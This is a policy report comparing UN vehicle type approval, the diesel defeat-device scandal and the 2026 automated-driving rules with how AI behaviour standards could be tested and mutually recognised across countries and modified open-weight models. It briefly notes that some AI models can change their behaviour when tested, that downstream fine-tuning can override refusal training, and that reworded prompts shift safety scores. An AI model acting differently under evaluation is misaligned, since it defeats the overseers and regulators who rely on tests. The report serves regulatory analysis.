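# Harmonising AI behaviour standards across countries and modified systems

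## What a behaviour standard is and how products are approved

An AI behaviour standard is a rule about what an AI system must or must not do when someone uses it. Examples include a requirement that a chatbot disclose that it is a machine and a ban on producing certain images. Governments have begun to write such rules for their own territories, but AI systems cross borders within hours of release. Carmakers have long faced a similar problem. A company that sells the same car in many countries has to show each country that the car meets its rules, and since 1958 an international agreement has let many of those countries accept one another's approvals. How much of this practice AI regulators could borrow depends on what they would be approving and at which point in a product's life.

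### Rules on processes, capabilities and behaviour

Much AI regulation consists of process rules, which concern the company rather than the product. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A company certified under it can still sell a chatbot that pretends to be human. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) states that the certificate does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, because the standard covers management systems and contains no technical specification for an individual AI system. The first harmonised standard under the Act, which appeared in October 2026, is also a process rule. It deals with quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and the other planned standards are still in development, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that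 the service keeps up to date.

Capability rules apply to a model because of what it can do, whether or not it ever does it. The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training. Training computation is only a proxy for capability, but it is easy to count.

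Behaviour rules apply to what an AI system produces. For example, China's 2023 provisions on "deep synthesis", its legal term for media that AI generates or alters, require labels on such content. An inspector can check for the label without examining the company's files or the model.

A model's behaviour can change while its capabilities stay the same. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a developer that trains its model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons. Another company then overrides that training. This adds no chemistry knowledge to the model, so its status under a capability rule stays the same, but it now breaks a behaviour rule that it used to meet.

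An approval authority can do little with a behaviour standard until someone has settled how to test for it and what counts as a pass. Levy and Perl found no numerical statement of acceptable risk, and no technical method for verifying one, in the AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST or the Council of Europe's AI convention. They hold up aircraft certification as the model. It allows a safety-critical function such as flight control to fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. Their criticism applies less to rules with a clear pass or fail, such as a requirement that a chatbot's opening message disclose that it is a machine. A duty to refuse dangerous requests is harder to test because people can phrase such requests in endless ways. No current system refuses every one, so legislators have to decide how many failures to allow.

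### One chatbot, from developer to customer

The Chinese technology company Alibaba develops a family of language models named Qwen. A language model is roughly a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a specification of how to combine them to turn one text into the next. Training sets these numbers, which contain whatever the model has learned. One Qwen model, Qwen3.6-27B, has 27 billion of them. Alibaba Cloud states that the company makes open-weight Qwen models available to developers worldwide through the sharing sites Hugging Face and ModelScope. "Open-weight" means that anyone may download the numbers, run the model on their own machines and alter it.

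AI Singapore, a publicly funded research programme, did this. It fine-tuned the model, meaning that it continued the training on new material, which changed the weights. The model learned to imitate the output probabilities of a much larger Qwen model on a collection of Southeast Asian texts (a technique called distillation), and AI Singapore then merged the results with other weights. The page for the resulting model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, last updated in May 2026, lists Burmese, Indonesian, Filipino, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese as the languages of the fine-tuning. The file is 34.4 gigabytes, and its licence lets anyone reuse it, including commercially. AI Singapore warns on the page that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and advises developers to do their own safety fine-tuning, so that work falls to whoever builds a product on it.

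Suppose an estate agency in Singapore wants a chatbot. AI Singapore's page includes sample code for a very similar one. The code starts with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software places before every conversation. Under these instructions, the model is a housing assistant and must use its two tools, a search of flats for sale and a mortgage calculator, before answering. A customer asks in Malay for a four-room flat near Tampines for under $500,000, and for the likely monthly payment. The model writes a request to each tool, the surrounding software runs the requests and returns the results, and the model writes a reply. The agency might also add a filter that blocks certain replies, or a database of its own documents for the model to consult, but these additions, like the prompt and the tools, would leave the model's weights unchanged.

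*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions of "model" and "system" are inconsistent, especially at the boundary between the two. It proposes that the model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, while the system adds an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Under this definition, the agency's system prompt and document database fall outside the model, as does the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. An adapter, which is a small set of extra trained weights added to the original, falls inside the model. Filters are harder to classify because some are themselves trained models.

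The distinction between model and system matters because customers use the system, and changes outside the model can greatly alter how the system behaves. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's model and argued that the model could already produce sexual text. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at what the developers had done around the model, including how they changed the system prompt and configured the safety constraints. A regulator who tests only the model would miss conduct of this kind, but testing finished products requires many more tests because there are far more products than models.

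Chains like the imagined estate agency's are already in commercial use. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* describes an earlier one that runs through three countries. AI Singapore continued the training of Google's open model Gemma 2 on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of regional text. The Indonesian technology group GoTo built its own family of models, Sahabat-AI, on the result, then put Sahabat-AI into Dira, a voice assistant available to the 38 million people who use GoTo's payment app each month. Companies build this way mostly to save money. Malay Mail (2025) quotes GoTo's chief data officer telling The Straits Times that training a model from scratch is "often prohibitively expensive". Rich companies do this for the same reason. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*,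 reports that the cost of AI models had pushed the gross margin of the US legal AI firm Harvey down to about minus 50% by June, and that the margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on China's Kimi K3.

In legal terms, Alibaba is the provider of Qwen. AI Singapore is a downstream modifier, and arguably also the provider of the version that carries its name. The estate agency is the provider of the chatbot if it builds it and offers it under its own brand, and a deployer if it buys one ready-made for use in its business. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, conclude that no single party has a complete picture of the risk. The original developer knows the model's limitations and known failures but not its eventual uses. The companies in the middle customise the model, often with less technical skill, and the business that finally uses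 the system understands the use but may never hear of the failures. This is awkward for any procedure that expects one applicant to answer for the product.

### Type approval and self-certification

Countries let regulated products onto their markets in two main ways, both defined in the 1958 Agreement on vehicles (United Nations, 2016). Under one of them, type approval, the maker submits a type of vehicle, or a part such as a headlamp, to a public body called an approval authority. The authority may leave the testing to a technical service, a laboratory that the country has assessed and designated. If the type meets the requirements, the authority declares that it does, and the maker then certifies that each unit it sells is identical to the approved one. Before granting approval, the authority must also be satisfied that the maker has arrangements for keeping production in line with the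 sample, which is known as conformity of production. In the United Kingdom the approval authority is the Vehicle Certification Agency. Other countries that apply the same UN regulation accept the approvals it issues, according to the agency's *UNECE Type Approval*.

Under self-certification, no authority examines the product before sale. The maker certifies that every unit conforms, and the authorities may buy samples and check them. The United States uses this system for vehicles, so its road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not certify them. The government publishes test procedures, but NHTSA (2020) holds that these govern the agency's own compliance tests, and that a maker need not design a vehicle so that the agency can run them on it. The maker is legally responsible for compliance and has some freedom in how it checks that its vehicles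 conform. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, European authorities verify compliance before a vehicle goes on sale, while American makers need no authority's approval to sell. No worldwide scheme has merged the two systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Worldwide level*.

Market surveillance, the checking of products after they go on sale, is as necessary under type approval as under self-certification. Volkswagen's diesel cars had valid European approvals when it emerged in September 2015 that their software recognised the laboratory test and limited emissions only during the test. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) traces the EU's reform of type approval partly to that case. The reform strengthened market surveillance and the independence of technical tests, and introduced EU oversight of the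 national authorities.

The EU requires high-risk AI systems to pass a conformity assessment before sale, but Levy and Perl, citing the legal scholar Ebers, report that providers largely certify their own compliance. For most of its regulated AI, the EU thus relies on something closer to the American method than to the type approval it requires for cars.

### Many rulebooks, and products that change

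The Singapore housing assistant would raise two difficulties under either procedure. The first is that it may be subject to the rules of many countries. Because of the languages it supports, a company could offer the same chatbot from Myanmar to the Philippines, and each government could demand its own test. The rules may also have different aims. Levy and Perl observe that China sorts AI services mainly by their power to shape political discourse, whereas European law starts from harm to individual rights. A single test report would satisfy both only where their requirements coincided, or where one government had agreed to accept the other's judgement.

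The other difficulty is that a product may change after it is approved. If an authority had approved Qwen, it is unclear how much that approval should count for AI Singapore's version, and even less clear for the agency's chatbot. Williams and colleagues argue that downstream changes can make rules on the original developer ineffective, sometimes by accident, since a legitimate improvement in what a model can do may also make it more dangerous. The original developer cannot foresee every modification, and the modifier may lack the access or information to see what it has broken. European product law covers such cases with the concept of a "substantial modification", a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the product's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) traces the concept from the EU's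 laws on machinery and on digital products into the AI Act.

Vehicle law has dealt with both difficulties for decades, sometimes together. NHTSA registers importers who bring in vehicles built to foreign standards and modify them to meet American ones before they can be driven on the road. Vehicle rules also resemble behaviour standards. Under the 1958 Agreement, technical requirements should be "performance oriented wherever appropriate and not design-restrictive", so a regulation on brakes would set a stopping distance and let the manufacturer decide how to achieve it.

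The comparison with cars is limited, partly because a model costs almost nothing to copy. This makes an authority's work easier in one respect, because a copy of a file is exact and anyone can verify that it is, whereas cars drift from the approved sample as tools wear and suppliers change. But the copies are harder to control. According to Malay Mail, people had downloaded AI Singapore's models about 235,000 times by May 2025. Anyone who downloads a model can alter it and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copies the way a carmaker can recall cars.

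No one can work out a model's behaviour from its design, either. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, contrast this with car crash tests. A car that withstands an impact at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because physics connects the two cases. No comparable theory predicts a model's response to one prompt from its response to another. When they took requests from a standard safety test and changed only trivial features of the wording, such as punctuation or capital letters, most models' safety scores moved by 5% or more, and in the worst case by 20%. They conclude that regulators should not rely on such tests at all, which seems stronger than their results support. If researchers can measure the variation, a regulator can account for it in the test, for instance by basing the pass mark on the worst-scoring wording instead of the average. Inspectors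 could not have used physics to predict what Volkswagen's engine software would do outside the laboratory, either. But that software was an exception, and the authorities could still rely on theory for the car's brakes and bodywork, whereas they have to rely on tests for everything a language model does.

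## How a vehicle approved in one country is accepted in others

A company that makes headlamps for carmakers around the world could face a separate test of the same lamp in every country. The 1958 Agreement often reduces these tests to one. The United Nations lists 60 parties, including the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and Australia, but not the United States, China or India. The Agreement sets out how the parties write technical rules for parts such as headlamps and brakes, and when they must accept each other's approvals under them. The rules themselves are in separate documents called UN Regulations. The current text of the Agreement, Revision 3, has been in force since 2017.

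### Writing the rules and choosing among them

Governments negotiate UN Regulations in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Six specialised working parties prepare the proposals, according to Connected Automated Driving, and one deals only with lighting. The present headlamp rule, Regulation 149, began with a proposal from the EU and Japan to simplify the lighting rules. It merged six older regulations, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 149* (2021) describes the merger as an editorial exercise that left the detailed technical requirements unchanged. Outside specialists take part in the drafting. The 2017 papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 149*, a page in an online database of vehicle rules, include several from GTB, an international group of lighting experts, on LED light sources and other matters. WP.29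 adopted the Regulation in March 2019, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Under the United Nations text, a new Regulation needs the votes of four-fifths of the parties present and voting. The threshold used to be two-thirds, according to *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide by OICA, the international association of carmakers. Each country has one vote, but the EU may cast its members' votes together, and these can block a proposal but not pass one. If the proposal passes, the UN Secretary-General notifies all the parties, and the Regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object within six months. Otherwise it enters into force for every party that has not opted out, including any that did not respond.

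However, a country may declare when it joins that it will apply only some Regulations, or none. When they joined in 2023, Andorra accepted eight and Viet Nam accepted none. Uzbekistan excluded 11 when it joined in October 2025, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. A party can adopt a Regulation later, with effect after 60 days, and can stop applying one with a year's notice.

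A country that applies a Regulation may keep its own national rules on the same subject. According to OICA, its only obligation is to accept valid UN approvals as proof of compliance. It may also accept vehicles built to American standards, or have no national requirement at all. The parties to the Agreement can therefore have different laws, as long as each accepts UN approval as one way to comply.

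### Testing and marking a headlamp

Suppose a manufacturer develops an LED headlamp and applies to the Dutch approval authority. It could have chosen another country that applies Regulation 149, but the Agreement allows only one application for each type. UNECE defines a type of lamp largely by the features that affect the light, such as the optical system, the light source and whether the lamp suits left-hand traffic, right-hand traffic or both. The manufacturer sends drawings, a technical description and two sample lamps, one for each side of the car. If the lens is plastic, it also sends samples of the material.

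A technical service, which can be a foreign laboratory, carries out the tests or supervises them at the manufacturer's own facilities. The general requirement for a low beam is "adequate illumination without dazzle". Two inspectors could easily judge this differently, so the Regulation fixes the points at which the laboratory measures the light. The laboratory also checks that the beam stays stable in use, including with a standard mixture of dirt on the lens.

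If the lamp comes in several versions, the authority has to test the one likely to perform worst and record why it chose that version. When an application depends on a significant question of interpretation, the authority must send its proposed answer to its counterparts in other countries and give them fourteen days to reply. This makes it harder for one authority to settle an ambiguity alone in a manufacturer's favour, but it only works if the authority recognises the ambiguity.

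If the lamp passes, the Dutch authority grants the approval and notifies the other countries that apply the Regulation. Each lamp then carries a circled E4 (the 4 stands for the Netherlands), the approval number, and the Regulation's number and version. A horizontal arrow marks a lamp suitable only for left-hand traffic. Where the UN's approval database is available, a single number can replace the mark, and other authorities can use that number to look up the documents.

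Every other country that applies Regulation 149 must now let the lamp onto its market "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking", but it does not have to accept every car that carries the lamp. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), a new car model in the EU has to meet more than 70 requirements, and manufacturers usually collect certificates for the parts and systems before they apply for approval of the whole vehicle. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), UN certificates count towards that approval. Countries can therefore start by recognising each other's approvals of headlamps or seat belts, long before they agree about whole cars.

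### Checks on production, changes and defects

Before it grants the approval, the authority checks conformity of production. It can inspect the factory, ask the authority of another country that applies the same Regulations to do so, or accept the manufacturer's certificate under ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management. It also agrees a control plan with the manufacturer, who must repeat certain tests at set intervals and keep the results for an agreed period of up to ten years. If a sample fails, the manufacturer must test more lamps and correct production.

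The authority reviews these controls at least every three years under the Agreement, and normally every two years for headlamps. Its inspectors may pick lamps at random for testing in the manufacturer's laboratory, and they send samples to the technical service if the controls look unsatisfactory. The country that granted the approval remains responsible, even if it later stops applying the Regulation.

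A manufacturer that changes the lamp must inform the same authority. If the change is unlikely to do appreciable harm and the lamp still complies, the authority only updates the documents. Otherwise it may order further tests and extend the approval, or require a new approval. Other countries receive notice of the decision but do not assess the change themselves.

Inspectors in another country may still discover that lamps on sale there dazzle oncoming drivers. Their authority then informs the Dutch one, which has to get the fault corrected and tell all the other parties about it. Meanwhile any country may ban the sale and use of the lamps on its own territory after considering the effect on safety, but it cannot cancel the Dutch approval. If the manufacturer has not corrected the fault within three months, the Dutch authority must suspend or withdraw the approval. It can extend this period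 by up to three months if no other country objects. For administrative faults, such as a wrong marking, the limit is six months.

### Old versions and new technology

UN Regulations change often; Regulation 149 was already on its third supplement by September 2021. Countries that apply a Regulation must accept approvals under its latest version. Since Revision 3, an authority may also grant approvals under an earlier version, but other countries may refuse those approvals once any transition period has ended. A manufacturer can therefore keep making an older lamp for countries that still accept it, and no country has to lower its requirements.

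A new technology may not fit any version of a regulation. Regulation 149 allows headlamps with filament, gas-discharge or LED light sources, so a lamp with another source would fail however well it lit the road. Revision 3 introduced a procedure for such cases. The Dutch authority could grant a provisional approval that applies in the Netherlands and that other countries might choose to accept. It would then send the Agreement's administrative committee its reasons and test results showing that the lamp is at least as safe as one that meets the existing requirement.

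The committee can authorise a full exemption by a four-fifths majority, and the authorisation stands unless more than a fifth of the countries applying the Regulation object within a month. Countries that object do not have to accept the lamp, but the rest do. Any time limit the committee sets must be at least three years. The Netherlands must also propose an amendment that brings the technology within the Regulation, normally by the next meeting of the lighting working party, or it loses the exemption. The procedure would be slow for AI developers, who release new models every few months, because the committee considers only files it receives at least three months before a session.

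### Common rules without mutual recognition

Countries can share a technical text without accepting each other's approvals. Australia joined the 1958 Agreement in 2000 but declared that no Regulation would bind it until it gave further notice. Its July 2026 headlamp rule (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) builds on the text of Regulation 149 but replaces references to UN-approved light sources with references to Australian rules. The draft of that rule, *Australian Design Rule 103/00* (Australian Department of Infrastructure, 2025), exempts manufacturers from the UN provisions on approval and production checks. A manufacturer can design one lamp for Europe and Australia, but a test report written for one market does not automatically satisfy the other.

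The United States takes part in harmonisation on similar terms. OICA points out that a self-certifying country could join the 1958 Agreement, provided it accepted UN approvals as proof of compliance. The United States has not joined, but it belongs to a second agreement, which produces common texts called global technical regulations. This second agreement has been in force since August 2000, according to the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles*.

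UNECE's *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998) lets a single party block a global regulation if it explains its objection in writing within 60 days. A party that votes in favour must put the regulation through its own rulemaking procedure, but it can still decide not to adopt it if it gives its reasons. Until it decides, it must report its progress every year. The Trade Compliance Center, a US government service for exporters, notes that national rules may remain stricter or laxer than the global ones.

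| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Common text | UN Regulation, which includes rules on approval and production checks | Global technical regulation, which sets requirements and test methods |
| Vote needed | Four-fifths of those present and voting | No objection from anyone present and voting |
| Main duty | Accept approvals under every Regulation the country applies | Put the text through the national procedure, if the country voted for it |
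| Way onto the market | One approval serves all countries that apply the Regulation | Each country uses its own procedure |

If the EU and the United States both adopted the same global regulation on headlamps, a manufacturer could sell a single design in both. The manufacturer would still need approval in the EU and would have to self-certify the lamp in the United States. WP.29 prepared its 2026 rules on automated driving in two forms, one for each agreement.

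### What harmonisation saves

*Tempting the Fate of the furious*, an article on the cyber-security of cars, estimates that developing a separate version of one model for a market with slightly different rules costs up to $50 million. This figure is a maximum from a 2013 source, so it is a poor basis for estimating savings across the industry, but it does suggest that small markets benefit most from shared rules. A cost of $50 million adds $100 to the cost of each car when spread over 500,000 cars, but $10,000 when spread over 5,000, and in the second case the manufacturer will probably not sell the model in that country. The article reports that manufacturers do withdraw from some markets for this reason, or never develop models for them.

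Most of that cost comes from having to build a different car, and a common technical text would remove that part even without mutual recognition. Recognition saves the cost of repeating tests and paperwork, which can also matter because, according to the same article, countries with identical requirements sometimes demand different test procedures. The effect on trade is harder to isolate because many of the Agreement's parties in central and eastern Europe joined it in the years before they entered the EU, so a rise in their car trade could have come from either change.

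Countries also have to keep their rules aligned after harmonising them. A December 2025 staff paper from the Council of the European Union's document register discusses EU noise rules that no longer match the UN Regulations on noise. That month, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) included the repeal of the EU's vehicle noise regulation.

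### The diesel emissions scandal

The EU's type approval system works on the same principle as the 1958 Agreement. When one member state's authority approves a new model, the approval is valid in all the others. The worst known failure of mutual recognition for vehicles happened in this system.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which harms people's health. The EU limits how much of these gases a car may emit, and until the Volkswagen scandal authorities checked this in a laboratory. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of violating American emission standards. The company then admitted that 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide contained a "defeat device", software that recognised when a car was being tested. In ordinary driving the software switched off the emission controls, which raised emissions well above the American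 limit, according to the European Court of Auditors.

European officials had been warned in 2011, when the Commission's own research centre reported that cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen was not the only company whose cars did this. The German government tested diesel models from many manufacturers in 2015 and 2016, and the auditors conclude from the results that the gap was a significant problem for most diesel cars.

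Carbon dioxide emissions followed a similar pattern. Between 2001 and 2016, average emissions from new cars fell by almost 31% in approval tests but by only 9% on the road, according to estimates by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Manufacturers had evidently found ways to lower emissions in the test that worked much less well on the road, and not all of these required software that recognised the test.

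The approval system gave authorities little reason to look for such behaviour. Manufacturers chose where to apply, so a country that examined cars more strictly than its neighbours risked losing applicants, and a model it refused could still be sold there with another country's approval. A country that found a fault in a car approved elsewhere depended on the approving authority to act. Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect*, a trade press report, states that before the reform only that authority could order a recall or impose penalties.

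This also hampered the repairs. Manufacturers recalled more than 10 million vehicles of various brands, but the auditors found from limited data that the recalls had little effect on nitrogen oxide emissions. In *Diesel recalls have stalled* (2019), the campaign group Transport & Environment complained that Europe had a single market for selling cars but not for recalling them. Most of the remedies were software updates, which the group considered inadequate and which countries carried out inconsistently.

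The European Parliament opened an inquiry in December 2015, and the EU passed Regulation 2018/858 in May 2018. It has applied since September 2020. Manufacturers can still choose their authority, and other countries must still accept its approvals, but more people now check the result:

- National authorities must test vehicles already on the market. The minimum is one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the country, and never fewer than five, according to the European Parliament. A country with three million new registrations therefore has to carry out 75 tests, of which at least 15 must cover emissions.
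- Technical services have to undergo regular independent audits.
- The Commission can test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.
- A national authority that finds a fault no longer has to wait for the authority that approved the car, as Autovista24 reports.

Separate legislation now also requires cars to pass an emissions test on the road, where conditions vary more than in a laboratory. The European Court of Auditors found that this had significantly reduced emissions of nitrogen oxides from diesel cars. It also noted that the temporary road limit was 168 milligrams per kilometre, more than double the laboratory limit of 80, and that the original proposal had been 128. Manufacturers might now optimise their cars for the range of conditions in the new test, so the auditors suggest that authorities also test outside that range. The 2018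 law lets independent organisations run their own tests, though the high cost may deter many of them.

There is less evidence on how well the market checks work. Member states had to report on them to the Commission by 1 September 2025, according to the Dutch journalist Peter Teffer, who requested the reports under the EU's access-to-documents rules.

### When recognition has worked

Mutual recognition did harm in the diesel fraud because it left authorities outside the approving country with little reason to test Volkswagen's cars differently and little power to act on what they found. It did not cause the fraud by itself. If every member state had tested the cars in its own laboratory with the same procedure, the software would have detected each test and the cars would have passed.

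Recognition works better for headlamps partly because an ordinary headlamp's beam does not change when it is being tested. A sceptical authority can buy one in a shop, measure the beam at the points the Regulation specifies and expect the same result as the first laboratory. An approving authority knows that others can easily check its work, so it has a reason to be careful. Repeating a test gives much less assurance when the product can change its behaviour during the test, as car software did and some AI models now can. For such products, authorities also need tests that the manufacturer cannot predict and samples from products already in use.

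Countries accepted the duty to recognise foreign approvals one Regulation at a time, for requirements they had already agreed how to measure, and they could leave with a year's notice. They also kept the right to ban a faulty product at home. A government that had to accept every foreign approval, even for dangerous products, would have much more reason to stay out.

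## How the 2026 UN rules approve the behaviour of automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted two texts on automated driving systems. Under these texts, the manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that its system drives safely. An authority or other assessor examines the argument, and after the sale the manufacturer reports what happens on the road. An authority can approve a headlamp by measuring its beam at a few fixed points, but it cannot approve a self-driving car this way because nobody can list every situation the car will meet.

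### The legal status of the two texts

The 2026 rules consist of two texts. The first is a UN Regulation, draft No. 185, for countries that accept each other's approvals under the 1958 Agreement. The second is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States and China. Both have the same technical foundation, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. A working group had been developing them since 2019.

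The UN Regulation was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July, opening the usual six-month objection period. Unless at least 13 of the 60 parties object, the Regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027. The secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles also expected January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about a month after the June vote, but the Regulation cannot enter into force until the objection period ends.

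The Global Technical Regulation entered the 1998 Agreement's registry on the day of the vote. Twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Russia, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It has no direct effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into its own rules, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

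The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and the UN text is less so than American standards usually are. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative said in January 2026 that the country is preparing a binding national rule that builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

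### What the system must do on the road

The UN Regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It applies to systems that perform the whole driving task under certain conditions. Some of these systems need a person who can take over on request, for example at the end of a motorway journey, and others do not. Systems that only assist a driver fall under other regulations.

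A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive the vehicle. The manufacturer must describe this domain, including its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. A manufacturer could therefore seek approval for a system that drives only on motorways, in daylight and when there is no snow.

Within its domain, the system must meet broad requirements, most of which contain no numbers. Under the January 2026 draft of the Global Technical Regulation, quoted by Sidley, "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". If the system cannot avoid a collision, it must aim to reduce the severity. It must also detect and respond to whatever is relevant to its driving, and obey traffic law. Inside Global Tech reports that the system must be at least as safe overall as a competent and careful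 human driver.

Such wording needs considerable interpretation. For example, the system must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. Read strictly, this could stop it from joining a motorway, because other drivers may have to slow down. A British proposal of April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would state in the official guidance that such ordinary interactions are acceptable. In May the experts considered a proposal by the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of other road users. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

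A system that cannot continue driving must bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition", usually a stop in its lane, on the hard shoulder or in a parking space. The handover to a human is harder to regulate. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council argued in autumn 2026 that the text did not clearly define when a handover begins. They also proposed that the system should abandon the handover and stop the car if the person has not properly engaged by the time limit.

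### The safety case and the tests behind it

Every manufacturer needs a safety management system, which covers how the company finds and controls hazards from development until after the sale. Independent auditors check it periodically. Because this requirement applies to the company's processes, the UN texts combine it with a safety case, a structured argument that one specific driving system is safe.

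A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, and must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. For the motorway system, one claim might be that the car can always stop before it reaches a broken-down vehicle. The argument would be that its sensors' range exceeds its longest stopping distance, and the evidence would include brake measurements, simulations and trials with a dummy vehicle. If every trial had taken place on a dry road, an assessor could reject the claim without showing that the car had ever failed.

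The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulation can cover rare and dangerous events in large numbers, but only if the simulated sensors, tyres and road users resemble the real ones. The manufacturer must therefore show that its simulation tools are credible and that it understands their limits. Proposals for the guidance, again from GlobalAutoRegs, add practical detail. Tests with users should not rely only on engineers. After a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the cause and, if the system contributed to it, show before approval that the final version deals with the problem. Test laboratories do not need formal accreditation, which seems a weakness because the procedure depends so much on their results.

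The assessor can then run confirmatory tests. Under the proposed guidance, it may choose scenarios based on the safety case and the description of the system, including some at the edge of the operational design domain or outside it. This makes it harder to build a system that performs well only in the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. But the tests may also be virtual, and if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, an error in it could mislead both the assessor and the manufacturer.

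These texts rely less on fixed tests with a pass mark than most vehicle rules do, as the Japanese co-chair of the working group told WP.29 in March 2026. An advantage is that a list of tests covers only what its drafters thought of. ETSC, the safety council that took part in the handover proposals, criticised an earlier EU draft on fully automated vehicles because its tests dealt mainly with other vehicles, even though the rules also covered city streets with pedestrians and cyclists. However, two competent authorities may read the same safety case and disagree, with no simple measurement to settle the matter.

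### Monitoring after sale

Manufacturers must continue to produce evidence after approval. They have to monitor their vehicles in use, investigate safety problems and revise their hazard analysis in light of what they find. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, they must report both "critical" and "significant" occurrences to the authorities. Each vehicle also needs a recorder for safety-related data, with protection against tampering.

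Serious crashes are rare, so authorities would learn slowly if they counted only those. A European Commission paper of October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, examined whether earlier warning signs could help. It tested how well simple measures distinguished crashes from normal driving, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 data set. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead rated the crash as riskier 88.3% of the time, and the time remaining before a collision did so 83.2% of the time. Chance would give 50%. These measures are useful for comparing fleets, but SHRP2 records human drivers, and automated systems may have different kinds of crashes.

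### One approval and many traffic laws

A duty to obey traffic law can require different behaviour in each country, even if its wording is the same everywhere. A car approved in Germany would have to observe the 130 km/h limit on French motorways and keep to the left in Britain. This is less of a problem with driver assistance, because under United Nations rules the driver remains responsible for controlling the vehicle and can correct a mistake about a local rule. An automated system has to apply local rules correctly without relying on a driver to correct it.

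The general safety standard also allows for variation between countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that manufacturers explain how they have applied the idea of a competent and careful driver, taking account of national differences. For example, a careful driver in one country may leave a gap that drivers elsewhere would cut into.

A manufacturer can avoid unfamiliar traffic laws by narrowing the system's operational design domain. A system prepared only for Germany and France can stay switched off in Britain. Britain could then accept the approval in full without any of these cars driving themselves on British roads. A European Commission (2021) draft of the EU's rules on automated vehicles would have made such limits easy to see, because its information form had an entry for the member states and specific areas in which assessors had checked the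 system against local traffic rules.

It is less clear who should do that checking. The authority that grants the approval may know little about traffic law in other countries where the car is used, and those countries may never examine the car. Each country could partly solve this by turning its traffic law into tests that foreign authorities can use. China has developed a method along these lines. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it divides driving into 12 core tasks with 398 evaluation criteria, which assessors check through simulation, on closed sites and on public roads. AAMVA, which represents North American vehicle administrators, suggested that regulators consider reporting mechanisms to ensure that automated vehicles follow local rules. Such reports would cover only detected violations.

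### What an accepting country may still check

Once the UN Regulation is in force, the usual duty to accept foreign approvals without further tests will cover automated vehicles. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to authorities in countries receiving the vehicles. The United Kingdom replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs. On this reading, a receiving country cannot use the paragraph to reopen the safety case.

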